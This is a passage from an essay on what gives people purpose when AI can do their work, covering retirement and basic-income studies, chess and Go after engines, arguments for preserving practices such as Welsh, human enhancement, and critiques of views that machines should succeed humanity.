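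In the trial, unconditional payments didn't make people idle or miserable, but they didn't make them lastingly happier either. The trial provides little evidence about life without work, because most recipients kept their jobs, all of them knew the payments would end, and their friends and neighbours were still working.

Retired people are a closer match, since many have a secure income and nobody expects them to earn. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite them as evidence that people without jobs turn to community, care, learning and nature. Research on how retirement affects health is mixed. Peter Eibich (2015) used the jumps in retirement at particular ages in Germany and found that retirement improved health, partly because people slept and exercised more. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths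 among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age when many first claim a public pension and some stop working. The effect probably depends on which jobs people leave and what they do next.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed unemployed people in Germany as they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. The most likely explanation is that once retired, they no longer felt they were failing at something expected of them. If nobody were expected to work, much of the misery of unemployment might disappear.

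That is the most hopeful finding for a society in which nobody is needed, but pensioners aren't quite in that position. They can look back on decades of being useful, and many still look after their grandchildren or keep the church accounts. Nobody has studied people who were never needed and never expected to be.

Usefulness seems to matter on its own, at least a little. In a 2008 study, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, with less money for each successive one. Some students' finished figures stayed on the desk, while for others the experimenter took each figure apart as they built the next. The pay was the same, but students whose figures were kept built about eleven on average, and the others built about seven. Building Lego for an hour is very different from having a career, but the students apparently minded seeing their work undone even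 though it had no purpose to begin with.

This is a problem for guaranteed jobs, a popular remedy. O'Neill and colleagues prefer such jobs, in fields like teaching, care or restoring nature, to a basic income, which they fear would leave a "meaning vacuum". They compared 417 occupations and found that automation, which in 2013 mainly threatened jobs people found unsatisfying, now also threatens satisfying ones. But if AI can do the guaranteed jobs better, the bookkeeper who takes one may feel like the students whose figures were taken apart. The refugees' experience suggests that a modest job can still help, as long as people believe in it.

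### Chess and Go after the machines

Computers have played chess better than the best humans since the late 1990s, yet more people play now than ever. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, and much of the growth followed the pandemic and the series *The Queen's Gambit*, but better machines didn't drive people away. Engines also play each other in public tournaments at a level no person can reach, but far fewer people watch these than watch the human world championship.

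Chess engines have helped people play better. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) found that early chess computers helped players who lacked strong human opponents to train with. The computers were an imperfect substitute because they didn't make the mistakes people make, so players couldn't practice exploiting those mistakes. Today spectators can use an engine on their phones to see at once when a grandmaster has blundered, which makes commentary easier to follow and a little less respectful.

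Chess engines cause problems mainly for the best players and for trust between players. Professionals now spend long hours memorising openings that engines have worked out. Magnus Carlsen, who gave up his world title in 2023 for lack of motivation, promotes a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions so that such preparation is useless. The rule that excludes machines keeps the game going, but it has to be enforced. Online, anyone can cheat with a free program, and Chess.com closes hundreds of accounts a day for it.

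Machines overtook the best players more abruptly in Go than in chess. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, and players tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. Part of the improvement surely comes from copying, since professionals study the openings that the programs play most often. Go has had no boom like the one in chess, but the number of players in Japan had been falling long before AlphaGo.

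Lee's reaction and the crowds on Chess.com are compatible. He had spent his life trying to be the best there was, and the machine made that impossible. Most people on Chess.com, like the bookkeeper who plays hockey, never had any prospect of being the best, so they lost nothing when a program became the strongest player in the world.

Bookkeeping differs from chess, which was already a game before machines could play it and so had no practical use for them to take over. When calculators replaced the clerks who added up columns of figures for a living, few of those clerks kept doing it for pleasure. Most people who enjoy chess today also spend their days doing things that others need, so their enjoyment may not show that games would be enough without such work.

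## Reasons to preserve human practices, and who should decide

A practice might be worth keeping even if people would be just as happy without it. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher and a socialist, wasn't defending inherited wealth or rank. He objected to treating valuable things as mere containers of value. He thought that someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one cares about the amount of beauty in the world but not about the statue.

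### A language that something better could replace

Suppose the bookkeeper grew up speaking Welsh with her father and is deciding whether to raise her children in it. The 2021 census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers in Wales. Suppose also that an AI has designed a language that children learn in half the time and that has no ambiguous sentences, and many of her neighbours are switching to it.

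Cohen would give her two reasons to keep Welsh. It has what he calls particular value, because she can value the language itself and not just the expressiveness that another language could supply. It also has personal value, because her father taught her to count in it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, argue that personal value is usually the stronger reason and that it comes largely from shared history. Most people, they suggest, would oppose Michelangelo destroying his *David* even if that were the only way he could make a better statue. Few would mind if he destroyed a statue he had just finished for the same purpose. By that reasoning, Welsh's history of well over a thousand years is a strong reason to keep it, and there is little such reason yet to keep the designed language.

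The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains the reason differently. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) presents his view that valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reason to cherish and protect it. If the thing is worth valuing, the person who values it does have such a reason. But nobody has to value everything valuable, so a neighbour who has never cared about Welsh has no reason of his own to save it.

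Two other accounts don't rely on Cohen's bias. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things that are part of their lives and are hurt by losing them. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance can be a kind of value, so a designed language might be clearer than Welsh without being better overall.

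| Why keep Welsh? | Does the indifferent neighbour have a reason? | Does the reason last if everyone stops caring? |
|---|---|---|
| It has particular value (Cohen) | Yes | Yes |
| She values it (Scheffler) | No | No |
| Losing it would hurt (Quigley) | Yes, to spare her pain | No |
| Its history is valuable | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters because AI might change what people care about. On Scheffler's account, if an AI tutor made her children indifferent to Welsh, they would have no reason to keep it, although she would have had a reason to object to the tutor. Anyone who wants to protect human practices from such influence needs to appeal to Cohen's particular value or the value of history.

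Nebel points out two problems with Cohen's principle, though. Nobody has to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a pavement, and the principle favours whatever exists now, so it gives no reason to restore what people have lost. For example, it can't explain why Cornish, which died out as an everyday language around 1800, was worth reviving in the twentieth century. A generation after the bookkeeper's town switched from Welsh to the designed language, the principle would even count against switching back, because the designed language would by then be the valuable thing that existed.

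The argument also leaves open how strong the bias should be. Suppose Welsh is worth 100 and the bias adds 10. The town should then refuse to replace Welsh with a language worth 105 but accept one worth 120, while regretting the loss. Cohen accepts that a big enough gain can justify a replacement, but he declined to say how much weight his conservative reason should carry against others. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on an academic blog, partly disagrees with that refusal. Without some such figure, the argument gives people a reason to hesitate but rarely a way to judge whether a gain is large enough.

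A practice can change and still be preserved. Pugh and colleagues quote Cohen's wish that All Souls, his Oxford college, should remain what it is, though not exactly as it is. Installing plumbing would fit that wish, but building a glass tower in the main quadrangle would not. Similarly, Welsh has borrowed words from Latin and English for centuries and remains a distinct language.

### Carrying on what other people began

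In his writing on tradition, Scheffler also argues that people who value something often want it to outlast them, which they can't achieve alone. When the bookkeeper teaches her children a counting rhyme, she continues what strangers began and relies on other strangers to keep it going. An AI could speak perfect Welsh for ever, but if no child grew up speaking it, the people who had passed the language down would have no successors.

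In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks they would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, would see little point in work that might take fifty years. Scheffler suspects that even music and scholarship would seem emptier, though people enjoy them immediately. By contrast, people already know that everyone now alive will die, and they carry on fairly calmly. He concludes that in some ways, the existence of future people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

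Scheffler is predicting how people would feel, and nobody can test that properly. The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that people facing the end might still find it worthwhile to comfort one another. People also study medicine even though they know humanity will eventually die out. But Scheffler needs only the claim that many activities depend on the expectation of a future, and that seems right. A parent who teaches a child Welsh, for example, has such an expectation.

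### The reversal test

Some attachment to the present is bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with a very reliable supply chose to keep it, and about 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% preferred the service they had, and about 6% chose the first group's more reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

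Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord therefore propose a test for anyone who thinks that changing some quantity would have bad consequences overall:

1. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad.
2. If the answer is yes, ask for a reason to think the present level is better than those on either side.
3. If nobody can give one, suspect a bias towards the status quo.

They apply the test to a safe, affordable treatment that raises human intelligence. Critics fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Yet hardly any of these critics want people to become less intelligent, so they must think the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. If that were true of three out of a hundred possible levels, a level picked at random would have only a 3% chance of being one of them.

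The present level of human intelligence isn't random, so critics of raising it may be able to explain why it is the best one. Evolution might have found the best level, but it selected for having descendants on the savanna rather than for living well in a city. The transition might be too disruptive, as switching to metric might be for the United States, but a society goes through the disruption once and keeps the benefit. The change might be risky, but more intelligent people might also prevent pandemics. A critic might care only about benefits to people who will exist anyway. But almost everyone agrees that swallowing lead paint would harm such people by making them slightly less intelligent, so it is odd to deny that becoming slightly more intelligent would benefit them.

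A second version, the double reversal test, deals with these replies together. In it, poison gets into the water supply and will make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly cancels the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to raise it by gene therapy if there had never been any poison.

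Cohen can pass the first test because he claims only that any change replaces something valuable that exists. If a small rise in intelligence would do 3 units of good, a small fall would do 3 units of harm, and the replacement counts as a loss of 5 in either case, the rise comes out at −2 and the fall at −8. He can therefore oppose both without thinking that the present level has the best consequences.

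The double test is harder for Cohen to answer. When the poison fades, people change just as much as the therapy would have changed them. Cohen might say they should accept a natural recovery as given, a third idea he briefly defends, but that has nothing to do with preserving what exists. If he lets the poison fade for any other reason, he presumably thinks people can become somewhat cleverer and still be the valuable creatures they were. His bias would then count only against changes large enough to turn people into something else. Bostrom and Ord admit their first test is less decisive about very large changes, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

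The test also applies only to quantities that can go up or down, such as the hours parents spend with their children. If someone objects to an AI nanny because it would cut those hours from twenty a week to ten, we can ask whether thirty would be better. Many parents would say yes, and that only their jobs prevent it, so their objection passes the test. The test can't be applied to replacing Welsh with a designed language, because that change has no opposite.

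### Choosing for the unborn

*Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* uses "bioconservatives" for people who oppose enhancement because they want to keep humanity as it is. It also reports an awkward question for political conservatives. If they are right that people are selfish, impulsive and nearly impossible to improve through education, why reject enhancement as another way to improve them?

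In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is not a political conservative, objects on the child's behalf to parents choosing her genes to suit their own plans. He argues that this differs from ordinary upbringing. A daughter whose mother pushes her towards music can argue back and reject what she was taught, but she can't undo a choice of genes. Habermas fears that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life, and that she and the people who chose her genes could never be equals. He allows genetic treatment for serious disease, because the parents can presume that she would have agreed to it.

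However, a child whose genes came about by chance can't revise them either. Upbringing can also be irreversible. If the bookkeeper brings up her daughter without Welsh, the daughter can learn it at thirty but will never have it as a mother tongue. Habermas can reply that it matters whether another person imposed the trait on purpose. That is plausible when parents select a trait to suit a particular career, such as a gymnast's build. It is much less plausible for a better memory, which would help the daughter with almost any life she chose, including one her parents disliked.

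### Mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should be open to what they didn't choose in a child, and that the drive to master everything damages this openness. He also worries that enhancement could weaken solidarity. People who see their talents as partly luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. If everyone could buy talent, the successful might think they owed nothing to anyone.

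Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass their test, because he seems to think that parents already control their children too much. His argument also applies well beyond genetics. An AI that planned every hour of a child's day to improve her prospects would give her parents more control over her than most genetic changes could.

But vaccination is also mastery over nature, and Sandel approves of medicine. He answers that medicine restores normal health, whereas enhancement goes past it. That distinction depends heavily on what happens to be normal, and people normally lose hearing and memory in old age. The philosopher Frances Kamm also objects that someone can want a particular improvement without wanting mastery in general. A mother who gives her son a drug to help him concentrate may simply want him to enjoy reading.

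### Becoming someone who no longer cares

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond current human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that much of what people value depends on human limits. Spectators care about a marathon runner's effort partly because they can imagine themselves in her place. A being that could cover the distance in a few minutes would be more useful as a courier, but its run would mean little to them. A radically enhanced person might find her old friendships and projects as dull as an adult finds a toddler's game.

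Bostrom and Ord use a similar comparison to defend enhancement. Children's minds grow enormously and their interests change completely, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for them, so it isn't clear why adults should stop. One answer is that a child becomes more like her parents, who have been through the same change, while a radically enhanced bookkeeper would become less like her father. She might be content afterwards, but that wouldn't settle whether the change was good for her, since she would be judging by her new interests, just as she refused beforehand by her old ones. Agar's argument gives someone who loves her present life a good reason to refuse enhancement, but much less reason to stop someone who doesn't love hers.

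Some enhancements would protect what people already value. Pugh and colleagues imagine a husband, Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces the envy. Cohen had suggested that even envy is part of what makes people the creatures we cherish, but Charles gives up some of his to keep his wife. Similarly, a drug that preserved the father's memory would conserve both him and his Welsh.

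### Worth that does not depend on ability

The Catholic Church bases its position on human dignity. Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks truth and God, while AI only carries out tasks. It concludes that people should regard AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. The note also says that people have worth because they are created in the image of God, not because of their skills or success.

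Pope Leo XIV followed with an encyclical, a letter on Church teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. The date fits what Leo XIV told the cardinals just after his election, when he compared AI to the industrial revolution and named labour among the things it put at risk. *Rerum Novarum* held that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, even if he had agreed to less. That rule helps workers only if employers still want to hire them.

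An atheist can't accept the Church's reason for believing in human dignity, but she can accept that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability. Most people already believe this about babies and the very old. If it is true, being surpassed by a machine doesn't make anyone worth less. But this doesn't show that any particular practice should continue, since people who stopped speaking Welsh, for example, would keep their dignity.

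### Handing the future to machines

Others would let machines take humanity's place. Musk's "bootloader" remark left his own view unclear, but some people have been plainer. Astral Codex Ten cites reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring people to future digital life. It also quotes a website for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, as professing "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would support their ageing parents for a while and then go their own way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods that let machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

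The most careful defence of replacing humans with artificial beings is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller argues that people have strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they would sacrifice comparatively little by doing so. He concludes that if we could design artificial beings whose lives would go far better than ours, we should leave the planet's resources to them and let our own species end. Nobody would have to die early, because people could stop having children.

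The case for replacing people with machines depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious. Suppose the Earth could support either people whose lives are worth 10 each or the same number of machines whose lives are worth 15 each if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. Replacement has the higher expected value only if the probability that the machines are conscious is above 10/15, or two-thirds. Nobody now has good grounds for being that confident that any machine is conscious.

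Someone who accepts Cohen's view would object even if p were 1, because Shiller treats humanity as a container for good lives. But Pugh and colleagues point out a gap in Cohen's argument. Particular people exist now, and it isn't clear that "humanity" is a further thing to conserve. The argument may therefore give no reason to object if everyone alive dies of old age and no one replaces them. Scheffler's work helps fill this gap, because living people want others to come after them. They might accept machines that took up their unfinished research and read their poems with interest. If the machines didn't care about any of it, the outcome would be no better for living people than the asteroid strike.

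Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that no machine could be a worthy successor to humans, though he grants that yielding to a better intelligence can look unselfish, especially given how much suffering people have caused. He thinks ethics depends on feeling pain, fear and love through a central nervous system, which he says nobody can build or simulate, so a machine could only imitate empathy, as a psychopath does. He gives little evidence that such a system could never be built, and having one doesn't make a creature fit to govern, since mice have one too. His argument does support the narrower claim that a being that has never suffered may misjudge suffering, and that it would be reckless to give it sole charge of those who do suffer.

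Preferring one's own survival isn't obviously a prejudice, either. Scott Alexander observes that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He also thinks that making a successor we could be proud of would take the same work as making one we could trust to decide our fate, and nobody has done that work yet.

### Practices that deserve to end

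Some inherited practices are cruel. For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. A girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects, so families that disliked the custom couldn't safely drop it alone. Around 1900, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In many places the practice disappeared within about a generation.

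Cohen would not have defended it, since he held that justice always outweighs the conservative bias. That priority may weaken the case for keeping people as they are more than he intended, because he also believed that nobody should be worse off through sheer bad luck, and being born with less talent is bad luck. Pugh and colleagues infer that he should support genetic enhancement for the less talented. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, agrees that Cohen's conservatism conflicts with his egalitarianism, but would give up the egalitarianism and require only that everyone has enough.

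A practice that isn't cruel may still trap those born into it. When the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school early, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. A child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off major choices before a child can make them. No upbringing keeps every option open, because growing up in one way of life rules out some others. But a community can teach its own way of life thoroughly and still make sure that those who leave can read, earn a living and visit their families.

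Permanently enforcing today's values would leave everyone stuck with today's mistakes. Suppose a powerful AI had done this with the moral opinions of Europe's rulers in 1700. Slavery would still be legal, and women still couldn't vote. People now are surely wrong about something too, perhaps about animals or machines, and they can't tell which of their beliefs will embarrass their descendants. This is a reason to keep practices available without making them compulsory, and to leave people with enough influence to change course if they change their minds.

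### Who should decide

Leaving the decision to individuals works well when it mostly affects them and they can reverse it. The bookkeeper can make chairs or stop. It works less well for a language, because the language's value to each speaker depends on the others. Suppose ten families in a village speak Welsh. The first will keep speaking it whatever the others do, the second needs at least one other family to speak it, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs all nine. All ten speak it until the first family moves away. The tenth then gives it up, then the ninth, and so on until nobody in the village speaks it. Each family made a reasonable choice, yet all nine would have kept the language if the first had stayed.

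Communities can prevent this by agreeing to act together, as the Chinese families did and the Amish do. They can also use that collective power against members who disagree, so a group's decision deserves more respect when its members can realistically leave.

Democratic states can pay for what small groups can't, protect people who want to leave those groups, and decide what legal rights people have to refuse a technology. Schools in Wales must teach Welsh to all pupils up to sixteen, although more than four-fifths of the population don't speak it. But majorities can also be hostile. In the nineteenth century, some Welsh schools punished children for speaking Welsh. A state also can't bind its rivals, and people who aren't born yet can't vote. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, that a larger body shouldn't take over what a smaller one can do for itself, is a sensible rule for dividing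 these powers. Under that rule, the state would decide whether to fund a school but leave families to choose which language they speak at home.

Neither a family nor a state seems entitled to decide that humanity should end, or to make all later generations into something else. Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to think before doing anything irreversible on that scale, which he calls the long reflection. Waiting can give up very little of what is at stake. If successors would flourish for a million years, spending a century to find out whether they are conscious would lose only one ten-thousandth of the benefit.

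But a century is far too long for someone who is ill now, so this argument applies to replacing humanity and not to curing Alzheimer's disease. Waiting can also remove options. If the village's children grow up without Welsh while everyone reflects, the choice is gone, so keeping it open means paying teachers in the meantime. Robin Hanson has raised a more serious objection, similar to Carlsmith's fear of an all-powerful authority, that whoever enforced the wait might never agree to end it. Enforcing an international ban on a few specific acts, such as giving an AI control that nobody could take back, would require far less power than halting change in general. But people can insist on enforcement only while they still have some influence.
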